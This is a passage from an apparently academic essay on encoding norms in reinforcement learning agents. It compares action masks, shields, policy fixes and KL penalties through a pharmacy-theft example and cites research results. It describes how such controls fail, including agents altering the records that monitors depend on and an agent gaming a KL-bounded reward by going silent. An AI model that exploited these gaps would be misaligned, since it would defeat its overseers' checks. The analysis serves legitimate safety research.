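If the state doesn't include whether the customer has paid, a mask that stops every theft also stops honest customers. Adding payment to the state fixes this, and such additions are common. In Zabounidis and colleagues' games, the mask depends on facts such as whether the agent has wood or is standing on a staircase, and "has paid" could be another. The case in the last column is harder because the agent can change the record that the mask depends on. The designer could also mask actions that alter the record, but would have to anticipate them.

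A mask can also depend on what happened earlier. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, write the condition for masking an action in a temporal logic that refers only to the past. For a shop where people pay after taking a box, the condition for masking "walk out" could be

$$\neg\textit{pay}\;\,S\;\textit{take}$$

where S means "since". The formula is true if the agent has taken a box and has not paid since. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can learn any optimal policy that satisfies the constraints. They also prove that such masks can express as much as shields, the monitors with memory that check an agent's choices. The facts in the formula need not be among those the agent uses to learn, so the agent itself might have no information about payment. This separation is convenient for engineers, but it puts the norm even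 further from the agent's own view of its situation.

Language models have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Their primitive actions are tokens, the words or parts of words they produce one at a time. Constrained decoding masks any token that would break a formal rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses that this restricts what the model can produce, "not what the model prefers", and does not guarantee that a program's meaning is correct. A grammar can ensure a model fills in a prescription form properly, but not that the prescription is genuine.

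### Masks added after training

Designers usually apply constrained decoding to a language model they have already trained, and this can distort its choices. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the problem with strings of five binary digits. Suppose a model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and a rule permits 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. If the model started again whenever it broke the rule, each permitted string would appear one time in 17. A mask instead works digit by digit. It allows either first digit, since both can lead to a permitted string, but if the first digit is 0, it allows only 0s after that, so 00000 appears half the time.

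*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. At each step, the mask divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens. After the first 0, the mask allows half the probability at each of four steps, which raises the probability of 00000 sixteenfold, from 1/32 to 1/2. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that to avoid this distortion, the model would have to weight each possible next token by the chance that the finished output will be acceptable if that token is chosen.

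For a norm on means, it matters whether the agent trains with the mask, because the mask doesn't block the early steps of a forbidden plan. An agent that learned to steal before the designer added the mask may still set off for the pharmacy without money and discover only at the door that it can't leave with the box, much like the agent that found the cabinet locked. An agent trained under the mask doesn't make this mistake, because trips without money were never rewarded.

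### The case for making some acts impossible

For some prohibitions, a designer may want a mask, which makes the prohibited action unavailable. If a robot must never dispense a lethal dose, the ability to dispense one has little value. Stolz and colleagues point out that a mask can guarantee safety when all the remaining actions are verified as safe. A penalty can't guarantee this because it only lowers the reward for an unsafe action, which the agent can still take.

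People also speak of some acts as unthinkable. A regular customer may never have considered robbing the pharmacist, and we would think less of her if she weighed the takings against the risk of prison on each visit, even if she always decided against it. On this view, a strong norm keeps a person from considering some options at all, which is close to what a mask does.

I find the comparison persuasive as a description of how she deliberates, but it doesn't extend to what would happen if circumstances changed.

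Someone with a disposition against robbery would recognise a robbery in a form she had never met, and she wouldn't rob a pharmacist even if the guard went home. The masked agents in the experiments had no such disposition to keep them from the masked actions once the mask was removed.

### How masks do on the five tests

A mask can easily rule out one means to an end and leave another available. If paying and stealing always work and earn the same reward, an agent that can't steal will pay.

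Masks do best at holding firm when the end matters more. The probability of theft is zero at V = 10 and at V = 100, and it stays zero even if stealing a repair tool now would prevent two thefts later. The agent will still leave home despite the small risk of a faulty card reader, because the mask applies to the decision to steal and not to accidents. A designer can still make an exception for emergencies by lifting the mask when the patient will die by morning, and a buyer's high offer would not lift it.

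Masks fail the test of what happens after a violation. The agent can't violate the norm by choice, but if it violates the norm by accident, it has no guidance unless the designer wrote a separate mask for that case.

A mask that blocks types of act, such as theft, works only if the facts it uses to classify acts are accurate. With a reliable record of payment, it can separate theft from the collection of paid-for goods, but it doesn't cover thefts that nobody described in advance. An agent that can alter the records will do so instead of queueing, just as it would if theft were penalized rather than masked.

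A mask only partly brings the norm into the agent's own choice. An agent trained under a mask plans around it from the first step, and at V = 3 it stays at home. But the mask determines which actions are available, and the norm plays no part in selecting among them. It can even be arbitrary whether the mask belongs to the agent or to its environment. One of the masks Stolz and colleagues designed pulls every proposed action toward the centre of the permitted set, and they show that training is the same whether this step is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. With other masks, the agent's learning updates do have to take the mask into account. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) cut off the part of a policy that lay outside the permitted set, and found that agents mostly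 failed to learn if the updates ignored the cut. Even when the updates account for the cut, they only correct the probabilities of the permitted actions, and the agent learns nothing about why the others are missing.

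## Can a norm be a monitor that overrides the agent?

A shield is a program that runs alongside the agent and intervenes when an action could lead to a violation. The designer states only what must never happen, and an algorithm works out which actions to block in which states, including some that look harmless at the time. With an action mask, the designer has to work this out.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank and learns to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve at any level above 93 litres,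 even though the tank is not yet overflowing, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the agent could not close the valve sooner to prevent an overflow.

### From a norm to a game

In the pharmacy, an algorithm would build a shield against theft as follows.

1. The designer writes the norm as a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. If *take* means picking up an unpaid box, the property could be

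$$\Box\,\big(\textit{take}\to(\neg\textit{leave}\;\,W\;(\textit{pay}\vee\textit{return}))\big)$$

Here □ means "always", and W means that the agent doesn't leave until it has paid or put the box back, and never leaves if it does neither.

2. A standard procedure turns the formula into an automaton with the same three states as the restraining bolt's: nothing owed, box unpaid, and violation. A restraining bolt charges the agent for reaching the violation state, whereas a shield keeps the agent out of it.

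3. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction. It covers everything that might happen and matters to the norm, such as how the queue moves, but needs no probabilities or rewards.

4. The algorithm combines the automaton and the model into a game between two players. The environment chooses what happens next, and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never reaches a violation.

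5. The algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

6. While the agent is running, the shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

The shield's automaton records whether the agent has paid, so the shield lets an agent that has paid leave with its box and stops one that hasn't. A mask can do this only if it refers to the past, and a designer still has to work out the mask's conditions.

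The game also lets the shield act early. Suppose the till and the shelves lock at closing time, and the norm also forbids holding an unpaid box then. An agent in the queue needs two steps to put its box back, or one step to pay if it has reached the front. With three steps left, the shield lets it keep waiting. With two steps left, the shield blocks waiting, because if the queue did not move, the agent could no longer pay or return the box in time. This avoids the deadlock that three masks produced at closing time in the previous section.

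However, the shield would send the agent back to the shelf even if the queue moved 99 times out of 100. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but only relative to the model. A shield blocks an action if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

The shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit the model, so if the environment does something the model excludes, the algorithm counts the game as won. From then on, the shield as defined allows every action. For example, if the model assumes that payments always go through and the shield observes one that fails, it would let the agent walk out with the unpaid box. Engineers would presumably add an alarm for this case.

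### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. It is a mask that takes into account past events and possible future ones, and like an ordinary mask, it removes theft from the agent's available means.

A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen an action, passing on safe actions and replacing unsafe ones. This works even with an agent that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, in which case the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. With such a shield, the pharmacy agent acts rightly at both V = 10 and V = 3, although it ranks stealing first in both cases. At V = 10, it ranks queueing second and leaving third, so it queues. At V = 3, it ranks leaving above queueing, so it leaves.

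If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn from an action the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options.

The agent can credit the blocked action with whatever the replacement earned. At V = 10, trying to steal is then worth 4, the same as queueing, so the agent has no reason to prefer queueing. Unsafe actions can become part of its optimal policy, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

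Alternatively, the agent can receive a punishment for each blocked action. If the punishment is 1, trying to steal is worth 3 and queueing is worth 4. Any punishment above zero makes queueing the better choice, however valuable the medicine, because the shield has already removed theft's advantage of 0.2V + 3. An ordinary penalty would have to exceed that advantage. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, and they conclude that under both options the shield has to stay on after training.

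The experiments give some reason not to punish the agent, even though it then learns less about the norm. In a 15 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting walls or another robot. Only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route. Shielded agents that were punished, or that proposed one action at a time, settled on worse routes. In a driving task, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded agent never crashed and learned faster without punishment.

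Alshiekh and colleagues don't report what their agents did with the shield switched off, so these experiments can't show how much the agents relied on it. The best evidence so far comes from experiments with masks, in which removing the mask after training sharply reduced agents' scores. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents, which had never had a shield, violated most of them. Adding a shield that searched a limited number of steps ahead made the agents safer. Training an agent to score highly evidently doesn't ensure that it learns to satisfy these properties, but a shield can enforce them even if the agent hasn't learned them.

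### Shields that work with probabilities

A shield built from a game has trouble with the card reader that sometimes fails without anyone noticing. If the model includes the failure, the environment can always choose it, so leaving is never safe, even after the agent pays, and the shield blocks every purchase.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the worst case with probabilities. For each action a in state s, they calculate val(s,a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if

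$$\delta\cdot \mathrm{val}(s,a)\;\le\;\min_{b}\,\mathrm{val}(s,b)$$

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the shield blocks nothing, and at 1 it allows only the safest actions.

Suppose the agent has to bring the medicine home. Paying in cash carries a 0.5 per cent risk of a violation, paying by card a 1 per cent risk, and stealing a 100 per cent risk. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk, so the agent can use cash or a card but can't steal. Now suppose the agent can also go home without the medicine, at no risk. The lowest risk becomes zero, and the shield blocks cash, card and theft for any positive δ. A relative threshold works when every option carries some risk, but if one option carries none, the agent has to take it.

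Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in Pac-Man, where its only purpose was to keep Pac-Man from being caught. The experiment therefore tested safety rather than a norm on means. The results below are averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
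| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield made a large difference in the smallest maze. In the largest, it raised the score, but the agent won no games. The shield covered only the next ten steps, and three or four ghosts could surround Pac-Man over a longer period. Covering more steps would have required more computation, and errors in the learned model of the ghosts would have accumulated. Even with the ten-step limit, building the shield for the largest maze took nearly six hours on one processor core.

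A probabilistic shield also provides no firm guarantee. It evaluates each action as if the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, so a series of allowed actions can still add up to a high risk. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) presents provable safety as the purpose of shielding and discusses the method's drawbacks and open problems. Work continues on shields that learn their model, in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and on guarantees for probabilistic shields, in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

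In the 2018 method, if the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues loosen the shield by lowering δ step by step until the agent starts again. This is sensible for a robot stuck in a corridor, but it would be dangerous if the shield enforced a norm on means. If a pharmacy had sold out at the counter but had a reserved box on the shelf, the shield would keep loosening until it allowed the agent to steal the box.

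### Why a temporal formula is not an obligation

Shields enforce formulas, so a shield can enforce a norm only if a formula can express it. Most shields use linear temporal logic, and Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this logic has no operator that means "it is obligatory that".

Suppose a formula φ did mean "the agent ought to pay". A trip to the pharmacy would then satisfy φ exactly when the agent complied with the obligation. ¬φ would mean "it is not the case that the agent ought to pay", which amounts to permission not to pay. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trip would comply with it and satisfy ¬φ. But a trip on which the agent pays would also satisfy φ, and no trip can satisfy both φ and ¬φ.

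The proof assumes that satisfying a formula and complying with a norm coincide for permissions as well as for obligations. A defender of temporal logic might reject that assumption, but the underlying problem is harder to avoid. A temporal formula describes what happens, and so does its negation. If "always pays" stood for the obligation to pay, its negation, "at some point doesn't pay", would have to stand for the absence of that obligation. But an agent with no obligation to pay may still pay every time.

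Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni therefore use formulas for a more modest purpose. If p is obligatory whenever q holds, the formula

$$\Box\,(q\to p)$$

picks out the courses of events in which the agent complies. It doesn't say that p is obligatory, but it is enough to build a shield. In their later work on Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues give the same limitation as the reason for writing down conditions of violation instead, as restraining bolts do.

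### Permissions, conflicts and duties after a violation

Describing compliant behaviour works reasonably well for permissions. If patients with a voucher may leave without paying, the designer can add "unless the patient has a voucher" to the condition. This becomes tedious when there are many exceptions, so Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni wrote an algorithm to automate it. The algorithm checks every combination of facts using a deontic logic in which rules can have exceptions and override one another, then produces a formula that forbids every combination classified as a violation. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations, but the algorithm needs to run only once, before training.

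The researchers tried it on a version of their travelling merchant that had to be environmentally friendly. Under one rule, picking up wood counted as deforestation, but a permission allowed the merchant to take wood if it had none. On the best route under the resulting formula, the merchant took one piece of wood, as intended. The researchers selected that route by hand because the shielding software was still under development.

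A second version also counted cutting down a tree as deforestation, but the translation was wrong. The formula could mention only the situations before and after an action, so it described cutting as being at a tree and then being at some wood. Walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood already lay fits the same description, so a merchant that already had wood couldn't walk there, even though walking harms no trees.

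If the designer ranks the norms, the algorithm can handle conflicts by suspending the lower-ranked norm while the higher-ranked one applies. Without a ranking, there may be no course of events that satisfies the formula, in which case the shield's game has no winning region.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more serious problem. The usual example in deontic logic is that you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. The researchers consider two ways of combining such a pair of rules into one formula and prove that each makes one of the rules redundant.

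Full compliance means keeping every rule. Someone who never kills never has to kill gently, so the formula for full compliance is equivalent to "never kill". Weak compliance allows a violation if the person then does what the follow-up rule requires. In most cases the formula for weak compliance is equivalent to "if you kill, kill gently", and the ban on killing has no effect. That can suit a law that lets people do something if they pay compensation, but it doesn't suit murder.

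The merchant ran into both problems when the researchers told it to avoid dangerous areas and, if it entered one, to give its goods to the bandits. Under full compliance it couldn't leave home, because every route crossed a dangerous area. Under weak compliance its best route went through two dangerous areas, one of which it could have avoided. The normative supervisor, which reasons about each situation directly, produced the intended behaviour.

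The same choice arises in the pharmacy. Under full compliance, the shield prevents theft but doesn't specify what the agent should do if it has already left with an unpaid box. Under weak compliance, repayment becomes a fee for taking the medicine, so the agent always takes the medicine first and pays later.

### When no safe action is left

If a violation is certain whatever the agent does, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has no action to permit, because none leads to the winning region. A preemptive shield would give the agent an empty list of actions, and a post-posed shield would have no safe action to substitute. The proof that this never happens assumes that the agent starts in the winning region and that the model is correct.

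The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues does the reverse and blocks nothing, because every action now has a violation probability of 1 and is therefore as safe as the safest one. The same happens after a theft if the automaton stays in its violation state, so an agent that has stolen one box could then steal the rest.

Both failures occur because these shields don't count violations or compare how serious they are. Kasenberg and Scheutz (*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, 2017) instead give each violation a numerical weight and restrict the agent to the actions with the lowest expected total. A separate algorithm can then choose among those actions by reward. If the agent must break one of two norms, it breaks the one whose violation has the lower weight. This method always leaves the agent at least one action, but the designer again has to assign numbers to violations.

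### Policy fixes

*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) starts from an agent that is already violating a norm. Its example is a self-driving car that follows every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists alarmingly fast. The designer wants to add a norm against this, but retraining takes time and the car is already on the road.

A policy fix is a new policy that minimises further violations and otherwise stays as close as possible to what the agent learned. The worst case for a candidate policy is the highest total penalty for violations that it could incur from now on, whatever the environment does. Among the policies with the lowest worst case, the fix is the one closest to the agent's own ranking of actions. Solving this exactly takes too long, so Adam and Eiter plan a limited number of steps ahead and then plan again. They use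 answer set programming, in which a program states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for one.

In the pharmacy, a fix would make an agent that has learned to steal queue at V = 10 and go home at V = 3. These are the right choices, and nobody has to retrain the agent. But the worst-case rule causes trouble when the card reader can fail. In the worst case, queueing and stealing both end with one unpaid box, so the fix treats them as equally bad and sends the agent home. If going home were impossible, the fix would let the agent steal, because the agent ranks stealing above queueing.

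Adam and Eiter took Pac-Man agents trained without any norm and tested a fix that forbade them to eat ghosts. They averaged the results over 1,000 games in a large maze with four ghosts.

| Steps planned ahead | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 83% | 2,126 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 85% | 2,156 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

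Planning only one step ahead removed most of the violations. Planning more steps ahead removed more of them, and the agent also won more games than the original agent. The average planning time was at most 54 milliseconds.

A game called Gardener was harder. The agent crossed a 100 × 100 grid full of walls, plants and frogs, and a new norm told it not to kill anything. On maps with 1,000 plants and no frogs, the average number of plants killed fell from 11.2 to 6.0 with one step of planning and to 2.7 with six. Frogs made planning much slower because they move unpredictably. On maps with frogs, each decision took about 6.5 seconds with six steps of planning and a wide field of view, which is far too slow to control a car.

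All of these experiments used a variant of the method that weighs violations against reward, to keep the agent from getting stuck. With this variant, the designer again has to choose large enough penalties.

Adam and Eiter's fixes cover only maintenance obligations, which the agent has to comply with at every moment, such as "Do not hold unpaid goods outside the shop". They don't cover "Return the box before closing time", because the agent can comply at any point before the deadline. A designer can partly get round this with the maintenance norm, since an agent outside with an unpaid box breaks it at every step and can minimise further violations by taking the box back. But if the agent plans only six steps ahead and the shop is ten steps away, the plan ends before the violations would stop. Neufeld and colleagues add that the method needs an abstract model of the environment, even in a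 later version for agents that use neural networks.

Adam and Eiter present their method as an interim solution until the agent can learn the new norm. This seems the right way to use the method, and implies that if a monitor keeps correcting an agent's actions, the agent hasn't learned the norm yet.

### Whose norm is it?

The agent behind a post-posed shield may try to steal on every trip and never succeed, because the shield blocks every attempt. The shield enforces the designer's objection to theft, while the agent itself still chooses by expected return.

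To prove that shielded agents can still learn an optimal policy, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the shield and the environment into a new Markov decision process, to which the ordinary results about learning apply. This makes the separation between the shield and the learner explicit. They note that, for simple norms, the learner can't distinguish this process from an environment without a shield. In Parsons's terms, the shield is therefore one of the agent's conditions, even though it contains a norm.

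We could instead count the agent and the shield together as one actor. Besides efficiency, this actor has the rule of taking the best action that keeps a violation avoidable. The rule resembles Raz's exclusionary reasons, because the shield's decision does not depend on how far stealing outranks queueing. This may be the better description for someone who cares only about conduct.

But a shield can correct every violation it recognises without making the agent less inclined to commit others. Training still rewards the learning part of this actor for any theft that the shield fails to recognise, so that part has an incentive to find one. Altering the pharmacy's records would work here too, if the model leaves that possibility out.

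### Shields and the five tests

When paying and stealing are equally efficient, a shield blocks stealing and the agent pays.

A shield built from a game also holds when the medicine becomes more valuable, because V appears in neither the formula nor the model. Probabilistic shields hold too, unless the designer lets them loosen when the agent stops making progress. Policy fixes hold only in the strict form that ranks norms above reward. The repair-tool example, where stealing one tool prevents two later thefts, is harder for all of them. If a violation is certain either way, a game-based shield gives no guidance and a probabilistic one blocks nothing. A policy fix that plans far enough ahead would steal the tool, because doing so leads to fewer violations.

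Shields do badly after a violation because a single formula has to drop either the original duty or the duty that follows from breaking it. Policy fixes do somewhat better because they keep the original norm in force and can make the agent take the box back, but they can't express a deadline for doing so.

Shields distinguish types of act better than a simple mask does. They can record whether the agent has paid, and the algorithm of Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni accepts explicit rules about which acts count as others, such as a rule that picking up wood counts as deforestation. Someone still has to write those rules, and a translation can easily cover the wrong acts, as it did for the merchant that couldn't walk past a tree.

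A norm should also be part of how the agent itself chooses. A preemptive shield meets this requirement about as well as a mask, because an agent trained with the shield learns to plan within the permitted actions. A post-posed shield meets it less well than any device considered so far, because the agent can keep choosing theft as long as the shield keeps replacing that choice with another action.

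## Can a norm be closeness to a reference policy?

KL regularisation leaves every action available, but makes it costly for the agent to behave differently from a policy the designer already accepts. In the pharmacy, this reference policy could be a model of how ordinary customers behave, so the designer doesn't have to list forbidden actions or define theft. For a single choice, the agent maximises

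$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

Q(a) is the value of action a, and β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the agent more often takes actions that are rare under the reference policy. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

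### The exponential formula

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective in a few lines. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so we add a multiplier μ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

$$Q(a)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+1\right)+\mu=0$$

Solving for π(a) leaves a constant that is the same for every action, and rescaling the probabilities absorbs it:

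$$\pi^{*}(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions. In effect, the agent multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose 94 per cent of customers queue and pay, 1 per cent take the medicine without paying, and 5 per cent leave. With β at 5, the formula gives the following probabilities.

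| Action | Reference policy | Agent at V = 10 | Agent at V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and pay | 94% | 95.0% | 48.6% |
| Take without paying | 1% | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Leave | 5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The ratio of theft to queueing is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.94}\,e^{(0.2V+3)/\beta}$$

The exponent contains 0.2V + 3, the advantage of theft that a penalty had to exceed. Theft becomes more likely than queueing when V is just under 99, and at V = 200 the agent steals on 98 per cent of trips. Raising β to 50 moves that threshold to about 1,120, but the agent then learns very little from its rewards. At V = 10 it still leaves without the medicine on almost 5 per cent of trips, as the customers did.

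### Human feedback and the Bayesian reading

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and its use on language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reference policy is often the language model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score may exploit that model's errors. The KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the scores are more reliable. Developers therefore use the penalty mainly because they don't fully trust how they have specified the end, and any effect on the choice of means is a by-product.

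Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a different justification. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among several that tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward, because maximising expected reward gives no credit for variety. With the penalty, the best policy has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential factor is the evidence, and the result is the posterior. The objective can also be written as

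$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

Z doesn't depend on π, so maximising the objective means making π as close as possible to the posterior π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same equivalence for whole sequences of states.

In the pharmacy, the prior odds of theft against queueing are 1 to 94. At V = 10 the evidence multiplies them by 2.7, which gives about 1 to 35. At V = 100 it multiplies them by 99, and the odds become roughly even.

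This reading works well for language, where the prior contains what the model has learned about fluent text, but less well for norms. A belief should give way to enough evidence, but a high reward for stealing is not evidence that stealing is allowed. Korbak and colleagues can express absolute rules. If a dialogue system must never curse, the designer can set the probability of every text that contains a curse to zero and leave the other texts in their original proportions. But the ban then comes from the designer's rule, not from the prior.

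### The usual and the right

Suppose the pharmacy also has a courier service that costs 1 and always works, but few customers have heard of it. Using the courier is worth V − 1, the same as stealing. Its reference probability is also 1 per cent, taken from the 94 per cent who queue. The formula now gives the courier and theft 2.7 per cent each at V = 10, and 34 per cent each at V = 100.

The courier and theft receive equal probabilities at every V and every β, because the formula uses only an action's value and its reference probability. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general property that the trained policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among outcomes with the same reward. An agent that respected the norm would use the courier on every trip, since the courier is the best permitted option. If a designer lowers β so that the agent uses the courier more often,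 the agent also steals more often, by the same amount.

Keeping an agent close to a reference policy can also permit behaviour that a norm forbids. In a neighbourhood where 20 per cent of customers steal, 75 per cent queue and 5 per cent leave, the agent steals on 41 per cent of trips at V = 10, although the norm against theft may be just as valid there.

Parsons argued that if people chose their means at random, an observer could only record how often they chose each one. A reference policy is that kind of record. Theft is rare in it because people object to theft, but couriers can be rare in it merely because nobody advertises them. The KL term measures how far the agent's choices depart from what is usual, so it can't show whether those choices are right.

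What counts as usual can also change during training. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If the designer of the pharmacy agent did this at V = 10, the probability of theft would rise from 2.7 per cent after the first round to 7, 18, 37 and then 61 per cent over the next four, even though the medicine's value and β stayed the same.

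### Norms that nobody wrote down

The case for a reference policy is that people follow many norms they couldn't list. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. When the reward was average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the highway moving freely but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. A designer probably wouldn't think to forbid this in advance. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so keeping the cars close to a reference policy modelled on human drivers already discourages it.

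The same advantage appears when the pharmacy agent can alter the shop's records. Altering them defeated penalties, masks and shields because all three relied on those records. Ordinary customers almost never alter records, so the reference policy gives the action a low probability without anyone having to work out that it amounts to theft. If that probability is 0.0001 and the action's value is V − 2, the agent alters the records on about 0.02 per cent of trips at V = 10, and 0.4 per cent at V = 100.

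The KL term also doesn't penalize accidents, because it compares the agent's choices with those of the reference policy. A customer whose card payment fails without anyone noticing has made the same choice as everyone else in the queue. Under a very large penalty or a ceiling of zero, the risk of a faulty card reader kept the agent at home, but that risk adds nothing to the KL divergence.

Sutton and Barto advised designers to put knowledge of how to reach a goal into the agent's initial policy, where later training can overwrite it. A KL term with that policy as its reference keeps the knowledge relevant throughout training by penalizing the agent for departing from it. The penalty also depends directly on how the agent acts, so two policies with the same return can incur very different penalties.

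### Imitating an honest customer

The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that keeping an agent close to such a model does not guarantee that it will act much as those people would.

Suppose that real customers never steal. An imitator trained on 100 of them would still assign theft some probability, which is 1 in 102 under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate. The 1 per cent in the pharmacy example could therefore come from the imitator's limited data. An agent that steals on 1 per cent of trips would then incur almost no KL penalty relative to the imitator, although its KL divergence from the real customers would be infinite.

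Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about how an ideal Bayesian imitator handles situations that have never come up before. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that customers are honest until the shop first opens on a Sunday, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Before that Sunday, it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that customers are always honest, so past data cannot change the relative weight of the two, which depends only on how much longer its program is. If the extra length is 20 bits, its weight is about one millionth of the honest hypothesis's weight. An agent can then switch to the reward-maximising behaviour while adding only about 14 nats in total to its divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

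More data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, whom Mixtral also played. A sentiment classifier scored the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the score was the agent's reward. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do. Either the reward from some strategy far outweighed the penalty or the agent never learned much, so they gave the agent a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

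With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence from the original model came from starting the silence, and continuing it added little. The agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original model better than the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent of the time.

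Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly say nothing to a student, so they think the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little. It also didn't test the theorem's claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple. But the agent did abandon an ordinary way of behaving despite a fairly tight KL limit.

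They propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the hypotheses is that customers never steal, theft gets a probability of zero. They prove that, with high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the trusted people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model. In the pharmacy, the agent might have to ask about the courier as well as about theft, but a person who knew the norm could approve the courier and refuse the theft.

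### Rare departures with very large rewards

The KL penalty is an average, so an agent can depart drastically from the reference policy with little penalty if it does so rarely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this undermines the penalty. They divide the reward into true utility and error, and ask how likely extreme errors are under the reference policy. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

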